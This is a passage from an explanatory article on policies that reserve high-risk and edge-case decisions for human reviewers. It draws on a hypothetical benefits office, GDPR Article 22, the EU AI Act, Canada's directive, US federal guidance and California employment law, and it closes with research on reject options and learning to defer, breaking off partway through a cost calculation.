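# Policies that require human judgement, not AI output alone, in high-risk decisions and edge cases

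## AI decision support and the rule that a person must decide

A decision-support system is software that gives a person an output for each case, such as a score, ranking, classification or recommendation, to use in a decision. Lenders use such systems on credit applications, hospitals on scans, police forces on suspects, and welfare agencies on benefit claims. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) describes the typical system as predictive AI whose simplified outputs "assist or replace" human discretion. A good deal of law and workplace policy concerns the difference between assisting that discretion and replacing it.

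Many organisations that use decision-support software forbid staff to settle certain cases on its output alone. The ban usually covers high-risk decisions, meaning types of decision that the policy reserves for human judgement because an error would do serious harm. It often also covers edge cases, which are individual cases, of any decision type, where there is reason to doubt the output. For both, the policy requires a named person or post, the reviewer, to judge the case. The rule exists to prevent sole reliance, which means settling a case on the output with no human judgement that could have changed the result. The software need not involve AI. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, also includes programs that run on fixed rules in its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

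### One application, from form to payment

A hypothetical benefits office receives 1,000 applications a day, and its decision-support system recommends granting 800 and refusing 200. The office treats refusal as a high-risk decision because a wrong one can leave a household without money for rent, so every refusal needs a reviewer's judgement. The office pays the 800 recommended grants without review, except for any applications flagged as edge cases.

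One of the day's 200 applicants is a woman who has just lost one of her two part-time jobs. The system's input data are her answers on the form, her tax record, the earnings her employers have reported and her earlier claims. From these it computes a score between 0 and 100 that estimates how likely she is to meet the conditions for the benefit. The system recommends granting the benefit if the score is at or above 60, the threshold set by the office, and refusing it otherwise. Her tax record still shows the wage from the job she lost, her score is 46, and the reviewer's screen shows a recommendation to refuse. The reviewer opens the file, finds the employer's letter of dismissal, recalculates her income and grants the benefit. The decision takes effect only after this review, through a letter and a payment.

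The reviewer overrode the system's output, but people could also have influenced the outcome at several other points. If a clerk had updated the tax record before scoring, the override would have been unnecessary. The managers who chose the data sources and set the threshold had already shaped the result for the applicant and everyone else who applied that day. A threshold of 70 would have moved some of the 800 into the group of 200. If the refusal had been sent, the applicant could have appealed.

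By the time the reviewer sees an output, the software has selected data and drawn inferences from it. The EDPS warns that deployers easily overlook these intermediate steps when they think of the human as the one who decides. In the woman's case, the fault lay in the first step, the selection of data, and a reviewer who looked only at the score and the recommendation could not have found it.

The software can also refer a case to a person, with or without a recommendation, which is called deferral. The EDPS gives a similar example, saying that a welfare eligibility system should alert a human operator, and hand over control if necessary, when income records conflict with the income an applicant declared. It adds that nobody should assume such handovers will happen by themselves. A system with no explicit deferral mechanism may register high uncertainty and still process the case. In the benefits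 office, the woman's file reached a reviewer because the system recommended refusal. If the same conflict in the records had raised her score, the office would have paid her without anyone reviewing the file.

### Deciding, monitoring and hearing appeals

"Human oversight" and "human in the loop" are used for jobs that have little in common. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) distinguishes some of them. With a human in the loop, a person takes an active part in the decisions as the system makes its selections. The paper's example is a researcher who checks each patient an AI system picks for a clinical trial against the patient's medical history. With a human on the loop, the system runs by itself while a person monitors it and steps in when something looks wrong. The example here is software that processes reports of non-serious side effects and flags those it cannot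 handle, such as reports with conflicting codes, for a person to resolve.

They add a further label, human in command, for ultimate authority over a system and its objectives. Their example is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI system's predictions of safety risks in a trial, which is hard to distinguish from a human in the loop. It seems better to ask what the person does and when than to rely on the label.

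In the benefits office, the reviewer decides each of the 200 recommended refusals before it takes effect. A supervisor with a dashboard monitors the totals. If recommended refusals jumped from 200 to 350 overnight, she could stop the system and have someone look for the cause. A reviewer working through single files is not well placed to do that. But the supervisor would not notice a wrong refusal caused by an out-of-date tax record, because one error among 200 refusals leaves her totals looking normal.

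An appeals officer reviews a decision after it has taken effect. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a survey of 41 policies, Green (2022) found that a right to this kind of later human intervention is among the most common safeguards in laws on solely automated decisions. He also points out that, unlike with review beforehand, the person affected has to ask for it, many people lack the means or knowledge to do so, and the harm may have set in by the time anyone answers. Appeals officers therefore see only the cases that applicants appeal, which leaves out people who gave up after the refusal letter.

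The EDPS regards real-time oversight as the most consequential stage, because a person can still intervene before the output takes effect. The rule that a person must decide applies at this stage. It requires meaningful human involvement, which means that someone with the authority, competence, information and time to change the result considers the case before the result takes effect. Monitoring and appeals can supplement this review, but neither ensures that a person exercises judgement in every decision.

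### Wrong outputs and wrong overrides

Such a system can make two kinds of error, and their names depend on what the office is looking for. The invented office uses its system to find applications that do not meet the conditions, so a "positive" is a recommendation to refuse.

| Output | Applicant meets the conditions | Applicant does not meet the conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse (200 a day) | False positive; a reviewer can override it | Correct recommendation; a reviewer should confirm it |
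| Grant (800 a day) | Correct recommendation; payment follows | False negative; payment follows, normally with no reviewer |

An office that used "positive" for eligible applicants would swap the two names, which often confuses people comparing error rates across systems.

Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. If the office raises it, the system recommends more refusals, so the reviewers' queue grows. The queue then includes some ineligible people the system would previously have missed, but also some eligible people whose scores fall just below the new threshold. Lowering the threshold has the opposite effects. A rule that covers only refusals can correct false positives but not false negatives, which makes sense if the office thinks a wrongful refusal is much worse than a wrongful payment.

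A reviewer's override can correct an error or introduce one. The reviewer who granted the woman's claim corrected a false positive, but a reviewer who grants a claim from someone with undeclared savings replaces a correct output with a wrong decision. The number of overrides therefore shows how often reviewers depart from the system, but not whether they were right to do so.

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and follow an output they should have rejected. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output and discount evidence against it. Green describes two forms from the research literature. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite available evidence against it, as when the reviewer refuses the woman's claim even though the dismissal letter is in the file. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, as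 when a clerk notices something odd in one of the 800 recommended grants but lets it pass because the system has not flagged it.

Durham Constabulary, an English police force, deployed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision between custody and a rehabilitation programme. The EDPS says they frequently followed the tool's recommendation and treats the case as a classic instance of automation bias. It gives no rate of agreement, though, and agreement alone would prove little, because officers who weigh every case carefully will also agree with a system that is usually right. Their reason for agreeing matters more. The EDPS argues that a decision is in effect automated if a person accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it.

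People can also defer to a system because of working conditions more than psychology. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used a profiling system that placed jobseekers in one of three categories, which determined how much help they could get. Advisers had formal authority to override it, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. An adviser in one of those offices might have recognised that a category was wrong and still left it in place.

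### From a French bill to Article 22

*The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) traces the rule to France in the 1970s, where a press report had revealed SAFARI, a government plan to link the state's files on its citizens through a single identifier. In the scandal that followed, the government drafted a data protection law. Its bill of August 1976 provided that no court or administrative decision involving an assessment of human conduct could be based solely on automated processing.

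In Article 2 of the Act of 1978, Parliament extended the ban to decisions by private bodies but limited it to processing that produces a profile of someone's personality. For courts, the Act dropped the word "sole", so a judge assessing someone's conduct could not use such a profile even to support a decision. By contrast, Green describes rulings by the supreme courts of Indiana, in 2010, and Wisconsin, in 2016, that allowed risk scores in criminal sentencing as long as judges kept their discretion over how to use them.

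The French legislators had few actual systems to examine. Djeffal recounts that a 1977 Senate report cited "crime coefficients" in the United States and warned that decisions could lose their "humane character". The report acknowledged that human decision-makers are fallible too. It also warned that people would generally avoid responsibility when faced with a computer, especially when a decision required interpreting the law.

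In 1990 the European Commission proposed a similar ban for the whole European Community, at first without exceptions. In 1992 it wrote that a machine's result has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and so abdicate responsibility. This is close to a description of automation bias. The Data Protection Directive of 1995 included the rule as Article 15, with exceptions for contracts and for decisions that a law authorises, and every member state had to adopt a version of it. The privacy think tank FPF (2022) found that authorities had barely enforced the provision before its successor replaced it.

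That successor is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016. It gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When relying on the contract or consent exception, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In 2014 the European Parliament had voted for a tougher text covering decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing. The final compromise kept only "solely", and lawyers have argued over the word's legal meaning since.

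The Council of Europe later put a version of the rule into its modernised data protection convention, and Green lists Argentina, Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa among the countries whose laws prohibit solely automated decisions by default. In policing, the EU's Law Enforcement Directive imposes restrictions much like those of Article 22, and a 2020 Washington State law requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact government decisions that involve facial recognition. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that a California law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement.

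The newest of these rules covers employment. On 30 September 2026 California's governor signed SB 947, which forbids employers to rely solely on automated systems when they discipline or dismiss workers, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The official digest in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) gives 1 July 2027 as the starting date. The law also requires a human to corroborate an output from the underlying information or other evidence when an employer relies primarily on it, a requirement similar to the wording the European Parliament failed to get. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of a system that flags an employee for chronic absence based on timecards. If the reviewer finds from the personnel file that the employee was on protected leave, the employer cannot use the output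 as a basis for discipline or dismissal.

### Two grounds for the rule

Supporters usually give two grounds for requiring human judgement, and the timecard example illustrates the more familiar one, that people catch mistaken or biased outputs. Developers and agencies make this argument in documents that Green collected. Northpointe, which developed the COMPAS risk score used in American criminal courts, acknowledged that the score can be wrong and wrote that staff should override it when their professional judgement calls for doing so. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which scores reports of child neglect and abuse to help staff decide which to investigate, defended its system partly by pointing to workers' willingness to use their own discretion.

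The other argument for the rule is that people have a claim to a human decision when the stakes are high, regardless of error rates. It goes back to the French senators' concern for the humane character of decisions. Green connects it with the principle that government should respond to individual circumstances, whereas an algorithm applies predetermined rules. He cites Reuben Binns's argument that individual justice requires human judgement wherever a decision involves ethical and contextual analysis, and research in which people found evaluation by an algorithm dehumanising.

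Policies tend to cite both grounds together, but a reviewer must do different things to satisfy each. Suppose that one day all 200 recommended refusals in the benefits office are correct, and the reviewers confirm every one. On the first ground, their work changed nothing that day, and the office pays for it to guard against days when the system is wrong. On the second, each of the 200 applicants received something they had a claim to, provided that the reviewer did weigh their circumstances. A second program that caught more false positives than the reviewers do would satisfy the first ground better than they can, but it would not give applicants the human consideration that the second requires.

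## Which decisions count as high-risk

The hypothetical benefits office requires a reviewer to decide refusals but lets its software pay grants without review. Another office might also require a reviewer for unusually large grants, or for decisions to reclaim money already paid. Staff can't follow a rule that a person must decide until somebody works out which types of decision it covers, and governments have done this in quite different ways.

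### What makes a wrong decision serious

The most obvious consideration is severity, or how much a person loses if the decision is wrong. Losing a whole income is worse than waiting another week for a bus pass.

Reversibility also matters. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which binds Canadian federal departments, sorts decisions into four levels based partly on how reversible their impacts are, from "reversible and brief" to "irreversible and perpetual". It helps to consider whether the harm can be reversed, as well as the decision. If the office wrongly refuses the woman who lost one of her jobs, an appeal can restore her benefit with back pay, but it cannot undo an eviction that happened in the meantime.

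A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or duties, for instance by granting, refusing or ending an entitlement. Legal effect is easier to check than severity but is a poor substitute for it, because a small parking fine has a legal effect, while a rejected job application may have none and still matter far more to the person. Rules that mention legal effect therefore tend to cover other serious effects too.

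The same error also does more damage to vulnerable people. Missing a month's benefit harms a claimant without savings far more than one who has them. Canada's risk questionnaire for automated systems covers effects on people with disabilities and on "equity-denied groups". The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed adding the "identity factors of the clients" to the descriptions of the levels.

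The last factor is the number of people affected. A fault in a decision-support system recurs in every similar case, so it can affect more people than a clerk's misreading of a rule would. But large numbers do not make any single case more serious, so they seem a better reason to test and monitor the system closely than to have a person review every case.

### The EU's list

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines high-risk systems mainly through a list in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), only the specific uses listed under each area count as high-risk, and adding a use takes a formal legal act.

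The entries are fairly exact. Under biometrics, Statewatch's *Annex I* lists systems that identify people remotely but excludes those that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be. The Commission's summary of the public benefits entry refers to the "eligibility of a natural person for essential public assistance benefits and services". An AI system doing the benefits office's job in the EU would fall under that entry.

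Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose for which the provider, usually the developer, intends it. The European Commission states that human involvement cannot change this purpose, so a vendor cannot take a benefits-scoring system off the high-risk list by adding a step in which an official approves each result. The Act requires human oversight of systems on the list, meaning that people must be able to supervise and control them, but the high-risk label does not in itself require a person to decide every case.

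Some listed systems can be exempt from the high-risk classification. Article 6(3) of the Act, on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, sets out four conditions for exemption, and a system needs to meet only one. The examples in the table come from the draft guidelines.

| Condition in Article 6(3): the system is intended to | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| "perform a narrow procedural task" | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for; marking exact duplicates in a visa file | Scoring or ranking the material; labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
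| "improve the result of a previously completed human activity" | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| "detect decision-making patterns or deviations from prior decision-making patterns", without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it | Comparing officials' completed eligibility checks for quality assurance | Inferring criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
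| "perform a preparatory task to an assessment" for a listed use | Giving an official the relevant legal provisions and internal guidance | Recommending an outcome in the particular case |

The benefits office's system meets none of the four conditions for exemption, since it scores applicants and recommends outcomes before an official reviews the case. It would probably still count as high-risk without those features, because the exemptions never apply to a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person. A vendor couldn't avoid the high-risk label by splitting the product into modules, because the European Commission treats them as a single system if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about someone.

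A list gives staff a fairly predictable answer, but it can exclude decisions with serious consequences for a person. In one of the Commission's examples, a lender uses AI to assess a company owner who is backing a loan to the company. The system falls outside the credit-scoring entry because the company is the main beneficiary, although the owner may have a lot to lose. The exemptions also depend, at least at first, on the provider's own assessment.

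The duties attached to the list do not apply yet. The EU had planned to start them for Annex III systems in August 2026, but postponed them in a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as machinery. In the meantime, a benefits office in the EU must still comply with Article 22 of the GDPR, which classifies decisions differently.

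### General tests and the weight of the output

Article 22 contains no list. Each organisation has to work out for itself which of its decisions have legal or similarly significant effects.

Whether a decision counts as significant can depend on whether the rule covers only adverse effects. In the UK, the data protection rules for law enforcement, under the heading *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), contain a new definition that has been fully in force since February 2026. Under that definition, a decision is significant if, among other possibilities, it "produces an adverse legal effect". The EU wording in Article 22 does not include the word "adverse". Read literally, it covers the benefits office's 800 automatic grants as well as its refusals, because a grant has a legal effect too. The office would then need one of the exceptions for the grants, most likely a law that authorises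 automated payment. Under a test limited to adverse effects, the grants would not need an exception.

American federal agencies use a general test and a list of presumptions. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a White House budget office memorandum known as M-25-21, defines AI as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant" effect. The effect must be on certain interests, including civil rights, privacy, health, safety, and access to employment, credit, housing or critical government services. According to the law-firm alert *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, this single category replaced two in the Biden administration's memos, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI.

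Vought then names fifteen categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including decisions on benefits, detecting fraud against government services, and federal hiring and dismissal. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories does not meet the definition must tell the agency's chief AI officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary. This is a useful model for an ordinary organisation because staff start from a list that somebody has already thought through, can add other decisions under the general test, and must record their reasons for removing any.

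High-impact status requires minimum practices, such as testing before deployment, an impact assessment, operator training, suitable human oversight and a chance to appeal. As in the EU, it does not always require a person to decide each case. Vought gives the example of an automatic safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm, so waiting for human approval would not be practical.

The phrase "a principal basis" makes the classification depend on how much the AI output counts in the decision as well as on what is at stake, a difficulty that the EU's list mostly avoids. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, August 2026 guidance from the government's personnel office, Kupor (2026) says that the output generally is not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the supporting record, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the AI-assisted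 work, because the official's own review justifies the result. He says the use is high-impact if officials merely ratify outputs, whatever the procedure looks like on paper.

It makes sense to place fewer requirements on an output that hardly affects a decision than on one that settles it. But an agency that believes its officials are careful can conclude that the use is not high-impact, and so drop some of the testing, training and monitoring that might have shown whether they were. Kupor tries to limit this risk by asking for documented reasons, access to the underlying record and quality checks by sampling, especially where a determination would remove an applicant from consideration.

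Organisations sometimes overestimate how much people are involved in their decisions. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), reports that most employers regarded automated recruitment tools as decision support, mainly because they thought people were meaningfully involved. The evidence the ICO saw indicated that the employers were in practice making solely automated decisions. This is a strong reason to classify a decision by its stakes first, and to examine separately what the reviewers do.

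### Canada's questionnaire

Before a Canadian government department puts an automated decision system into use, it answers 65 questions about risk in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The answers can add up to 169 points: 55 for the data, 52 for the impact on people, 22 for the project, 17 for the system, 15 for the algorithm and 8 for the type of decision. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, such as consultation, audit trails and privacy safeguards. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from its risk score. The resulting percentage places the system in one of four levels.

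The table combines those percentages with requirements from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive.

| Level | Score | Typical impacts | Who decides | Staff training | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | The system may decide without a person | None | None |
| II | 26–50% | Likely reversible, short-term | The system may decide without a person | Documentation | None |
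| III | 51–75% | Difficult to reverse, ongoing | A person makes the final decision, with set points for human intervention along the way | Documentation and courses | Deputy head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible, perpetual | As for level III | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion | Treasury Board |

The Government of Canada amended both the directive and the tool on 24 June 2025. According to its *Progress on AI in government*, the changes concern transparency, senior accountability, testing and consistency with other policies. The 2026 version of the tool still ties the extent of human involvement to the level.

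Of the schemes compared here, Canada's most clearly links a classification to a duty for a person to decide, so the way the score is calculated matters. Suppose the invented benefits office were a Canadian department and its system scored 90 of 169 points. That is 53%, or level III, so a person would have to make the final decision. If the office also earned 62 of the 77 mitigation points, a 15% deduction would reduce the score to 76.5, or 45%. The system would then fall to level II and could decide alone under the 2023 text. The same would happen with any score from 87 to 99. The deduction would reflect the office's better consultation, records and safeguards, but a refused claimant would still have just as much to lose.

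Under these weights, a system with the highest possible scores for both impact and type of decision would have only 60 points, or 36%, and would stay at level II unless it gained at least 27 more from the other four areas. Real systems do collect points there, particularly if they use sensitive personal data. But the questionnaire measures the risk of an automation project as a whole, so a department can't tell directly from the total whether one type of decision is too serious to leave to software.

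Departments are instructed to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This seems the wrong way round for a risk assessment, because a department that has never examined how its system treats disabled claimants can score lower than one that has examined it and found a problem. The tool offers some protection against a careless first attempt, since departments must complete it at the design stage and again before launch, and publish the final version.

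These schemes also differ in the kind of software they cover. The Canadian directive includes systems that run on fixed rules if they replace or assist judgement. Vought excludes systems that run entirely on rules defined by people. A benefits system built from several hundred hand-written rules could therefore be subject to assessment in Canada but fall outside the American definition, even though a refusal would affect the claimant in the same way.

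### The argument over employment

In 2025 California's legislature passed SB 7, a first attempt at the "No Robo Bosses" Act, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. *California Passes "No Robo Bosses" Act* (Rubin, 2025), a law-firm analysis written before the veto, called the bill's scope "incredibly" broad. The bill defined an "employment-related decision" as one that "materially impacts a worker's wages, benefits, compensation, work hours, work schedule", hiring, promotion, job tasks, training, productivity requirements and more.

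SB 7 barred employers from relying solely on a system's output in just three kinds of decision: discipline, termination and "deactivation", the gig economy's term for cutting off a worker's access to an app. The bill's broad definition mainly determined when employers had to tell workers about a system and what data they could feed into it.

SB 947, the successor that Newsom signed in September 2026, keeps the ban for discipline and termination. National Law Review explains that it requires employers to notify an employee only after relying primarily on a system to discipline or dismiss them, whereas SB 7 would have required notice before a system was used for nearly any employment decision. The two bills therefore differ much more in the notice they require than in the decisions they reserve for people, and neither reserves hiring decisions.

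Other state laws set different thresholds, and rules differ even within California. National Law Review's comparison shows that California's privacy regulations, which apply to automated decisions from January 2027, count hiring, pay, promotion and the assignment of work as "significant decisions". Those regulations apply only when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The state's anti-discrimination rules on employment also cover systems that only facilitate a decision.

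Colorado's SB 26-189, enacted on 14 May 2026 and in force from 1 January 2027, applies when an employer uses automated technology to "materially influence" a "consequential decision". The employer must notify people when they encounter the system and again within 30 days of an adverse outcome. They can then ask for meaningful human review and reconsideration. A rejected applicant who doesn't ask may never have a person look at the file. A law can therefore cover many kinds of decisions but require human judgement before few or none of them are made.

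### Three hard examples

Suppose the benefits office adds software that flags claims for possible fraud, and a flag only prompts an investigator to open a file. The flag doesn't change the claimant's entitlement, so an office applying Article 22 might well decide that it has no legal or similarly significant effect. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* is broader. It counts "launching an investigation into an individual's conduct" as an administrative decision, and it includes software that estimates the probability of fraud. The American presumption also covers fraud detection if the output is a principal basis for a decision or action, and opening a file is arguably an action.

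Whether the EU classifies a decision as high-risk can depend on who runs the software. In one of the European Commission's examples, an accounting firm that is legally required to detect money laundering uses AI to do so. The firm acts on its own behalf, so its system does not count as a law enforcement system, even though being flagged could have serious consequences for the client.

For the benefits office, what happens to the claimant during the inquiry matters most. If payments continue, a false flag may lead to an awkward interview. If the office suspends payments until the investigator has finished, she has no rent money, just as if her claim had been refused. The office should therefore treat suspension as a high-risk decision and have a reviewer judge it, even if it officially classes the flag as only a request for information.

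A ranking that determines who is seen first can be just as hard to classify, because nobody has been turned down. If the office's reviewers can handle only 150 of the 200 recommended refusals a day and the software puts the highest scores first, fifty people are left waiting. The next morning 200 new cases arrive, and many go ahead of those fifty. Someone with a low score could wait for weeks without being refused, whereas in a queue ordered by date everyone would share the delay.

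The Government of Canada applies its directive to triage by criteria that the software has worked out, but not to triage by fixed legal rules such as age or province. The EU's list of high-risk systems includes those that set priorities for emergency services, and the Commission does not accept ranking as a narrow procedural task. A workable test for an office is whether being last in the queue could cause harm that a later favourable decision would not repair. A few weeks without a decision on rent support would probably meet this test, while a few days' delay for a parking permit would not.

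The third example is a large number of small decisions. Suppose a faulty formula takes €4 a month from each of 50,000 recipients. Together they lose €200,000 a month, but no individual loss looks serious enough for Article 22 or for a list of grave decisions. Calling each deduction high-risk would not help much, because a reviewer who opened one file would see a difference of €4 and little reason to question it. The office needs somebody to examine the formula and the totals. Canada's questionnaire has an advantage here because it assesses the whole system and includes effects on communities.

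Small losses can also accumulate for one person. If scheduling software cuts a warehouse worker's 40-hour week by one hour each week, she has lost a quarter of her hours after ten weeks, though no single cut looks like a dismissal. SB 7's broad definition included work hours and schedules, so it would at least have covered the software, but SB 947 does not. An employer's own policy could require a person to judge any cut that takes the total reduction over three months past a set limit.

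### Drawing the line too widely or too narrowly

If an organisation reserves too many decisions, reviewers have less time for the serious ones. Suppose the benefits office has ten reviewers who each spend seven hours a day on 200 refusals between them, which gives them 21 minutes per case. If the office also reserved the 800 daily grants, they would have just over four minutes per case, unless it hired another forty people. A reviewer would then be less likely to reach the dismissal letter in the woman's file. Eligible applicants would also wait longer for money that the software could have paid at once.

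Officials cite this burden to justify narrower categories. The European Commission says the limited list in Annex III avoids unnecessary burdens on most AI systems in the eight areas. Kupor goes further and warns that agencies may be harming the efficiency and quality of federal hiring by failing to adopt AI, though his memorandum includes no measurements of this harm.

If the high-risk category is too narrow, software decides serious cases without human review. This mistake is harder to notice than making the category too broad. A manager can see a long queue of cases reserved for review, but wrongful decisions outside the category come to light only if the people affected complain or someone looks for them. An office that responds only to the problems it can see will therefore tend to keep narrowing the category, sometimes simply by giving a decision a milder name.

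## Recognising edge cases

A policy can list the types of decision that are too serious to leave to software, but nobody can list edge cases in advance. One type of decision may produce a thousand sound outputs and one doubtful one, and the office has to find the doubtful one among the rest. In the invented benefits office, the two categories combine like this:

| | No reason to doubt the output | Reason to doubt the output (edge case) |
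|---|---|---|
| **High-risk decision (refusal)** | All records show an income far above the limit; a reviewer decides | The tax record shows a wage from a job that has ended; a reviewer decides |
| **Other decision (grant)** | All records show no income and no savings; the software pays | The employer reports twice the income that the applicant declared; a reviewer decides |

A reviewer checks every refusal, so spotting an edge case there mainly helps the reviewer know where to look. Among the 800 recommended grants, spotting one determines whether anyone opens the file.

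### Signs that an output may be wrong

Low confidence is the easiest sign to use because most scoring software already produces some measure of confidence. In the benefits office, a score of 62 means an estimated 38% chance that the applicant does not qualify, while a score of 97 means a 3% chance. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "ambiguity rejection" for withholding an output when the model cannot determine the right answer from the data it has. More training data will not always help, because a model cannot separate two applicants whose records are identical when only one of them qualifies.

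An applicant can also be unlike anyone in the training data. Suppose the office trained its system on people with ordinary wages, and someone applies whose whole income is tips paid through an app that launched last month. The model will still compute a score, possibly a very high one. Hendrickx and colleagues explain that most common classifiers, including logistic regression, decision trees and standard neural networks, learn how inputs relate to answers but not how common the inputs are. They can therefore support ambiguity rejection but not novelty rejection. For novelty rejection, the office needs a separate check of how close each new application is to the training data, which it can run before the scoring model. This check is easy to add to an existing system, but it cannot detect cases that look ordinary and that the model gets wrong.

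Fixed checks can detect missing and conflicting data without statistics. For example, they can catch an empty income field, or a gap of more than €200 a month between the applicant's form and the employer's report. Without such a check, the software may fill the empty field with an average and produce a score that looks as reliable as any other.

The hardest edge cases to recognise are those that depend on a circumstance the system does not record. Suppose the benefit rules take account of child maintenance but the application form has no question about it. Among applicants who give a certain set of answers, 19 in 20 qualify, and the other does not because of the maintenance she receives. A model that estimated this rate perfectly would give all 20 a 95% chance of qualifying, and nothing in her data would show that she does not qualify.

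### The reject option

In 1957, the engineer C. K. Chow published a version of the idea that a classifier should sometimes give no answer, in a paper on character recognition. He set out the best possible rejection rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Hellman and Raviv (1970) state the rule for two possible answers in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*. The classifier estimates the probability of each answer and rejects the case, giving no answer, if the larger probability is below a threshold t. The value of t depends on how harmful an error is compared with a rejection.

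With t at 0.9, the benefits software would decide cases that score 90 and above or 10 and below, and send the rest to a human reviewer. The woman who lost one of her jobs scored 46, so the larger probability is 0.54 and her case would go to a reviewer. Raising t to 0.95 would reduce errors among the cases the software decides, but it would also send more cases to reviewers. Researchers plot this trade-off as an error-reject curve.

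*Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of remote-sensing image classification, shows that Chow's rule is guaranteed to be optimal only if the probability estimates are correct. It proposes a separate threshold for each class as a partial remedy for errors in the estimates. The benefits office has another reason to use separate thresholds, because a wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong grant.

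### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assigns every rejection the same penalty, as if the person who receives the cases were equally accurate on every one. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) replaces this constant with the person's expected error on the particular case. The paper calls this approach learning to defer and proves that the reject option is the special case in which the person's error is constant.

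One example is a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is poor at recognising the non-pigmented kind. Under the reject option, it would pass those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. Similarly, if a decision-maker treats one group unfairly, a less biased model should defer to them less often on that group's cases.

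Madras and colleagues found that learning to defer made the combined system more accurate and less biased in their experiments. They had trouble obtaining real decision data, so they simulated three kinds of human decision-maker: one very accurate, one strongly biased, and one whose accuracy varied between groups. The results support the method where human errors follow a pattern that the model can learn. They are weaker evidence for real offices, where a tired reviewer may get a case wrong that she would have got right when rested.

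Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that when all errors count equally and consulting a person carries no penalty, the best rule is to defer whenever the model is no more likely than the person to be right. They train the model with deferral as an extra possible answer, using past cases that include both the correct answer and the person's decision.

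Mozannar and Sontag show that training the model first, estimating the person's accuracy separately and then comparing the two can fail when the model is too simple to handle every kind of case. Suppose the benefits software can learn to score either employees or self-employed applicants well, but not both, and that reviewers never make mistakes about employees, who are the majority. Software trained on all applicants may end up mediocre at both. If its training takes the reviewers into account, it can specialise in the self-employed and leave employees to the reviewers.

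That solution would also give the reviewers too many files, and it assumes that the office knows how well they do on each kind of case. The benefits office has records of reviewers' decisions on refusals but almost none on grants. Recent research addresses some of these practical problems. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deals with experts whose availability changes over time, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a 2025 method for handling missing expert judgements and controlling workload.

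### When a review is worth its cost

A short calculation can give an office much of the benefit of these methods. Let p be the chance that the tool's output is wrong in a given case, q the chance that the reviewer gets it wrong, C the harm of an error, and r the cost of a review, with C and r in euros.

If the office acts on the output, the expected harm is p × C. If it sends the case to a reviewer, it pays r and still faces an expected harm of q × C. Review is therefore worthwhile when

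p × C > r + q × C

or, dividing both sides by C, when p > q + r/C. The threshold can never fall below the reviewer's own error rate, and it rises above that rate by more when little is at stake. Mozannar and Sontag allow for an added cost of asking the person, and the cost of deferral in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) has the same form as the right-hand side, a multiple of the expert's error plus a fixed amount.

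Suppose the benefits office's reviewers err in 3% of cases (q = 0.03) and a review costs €20 (r = 20). The office puts the harm of a wrong refusal at €5,000 and that of a wrong grant at only €100, because it recovers most overpayments.

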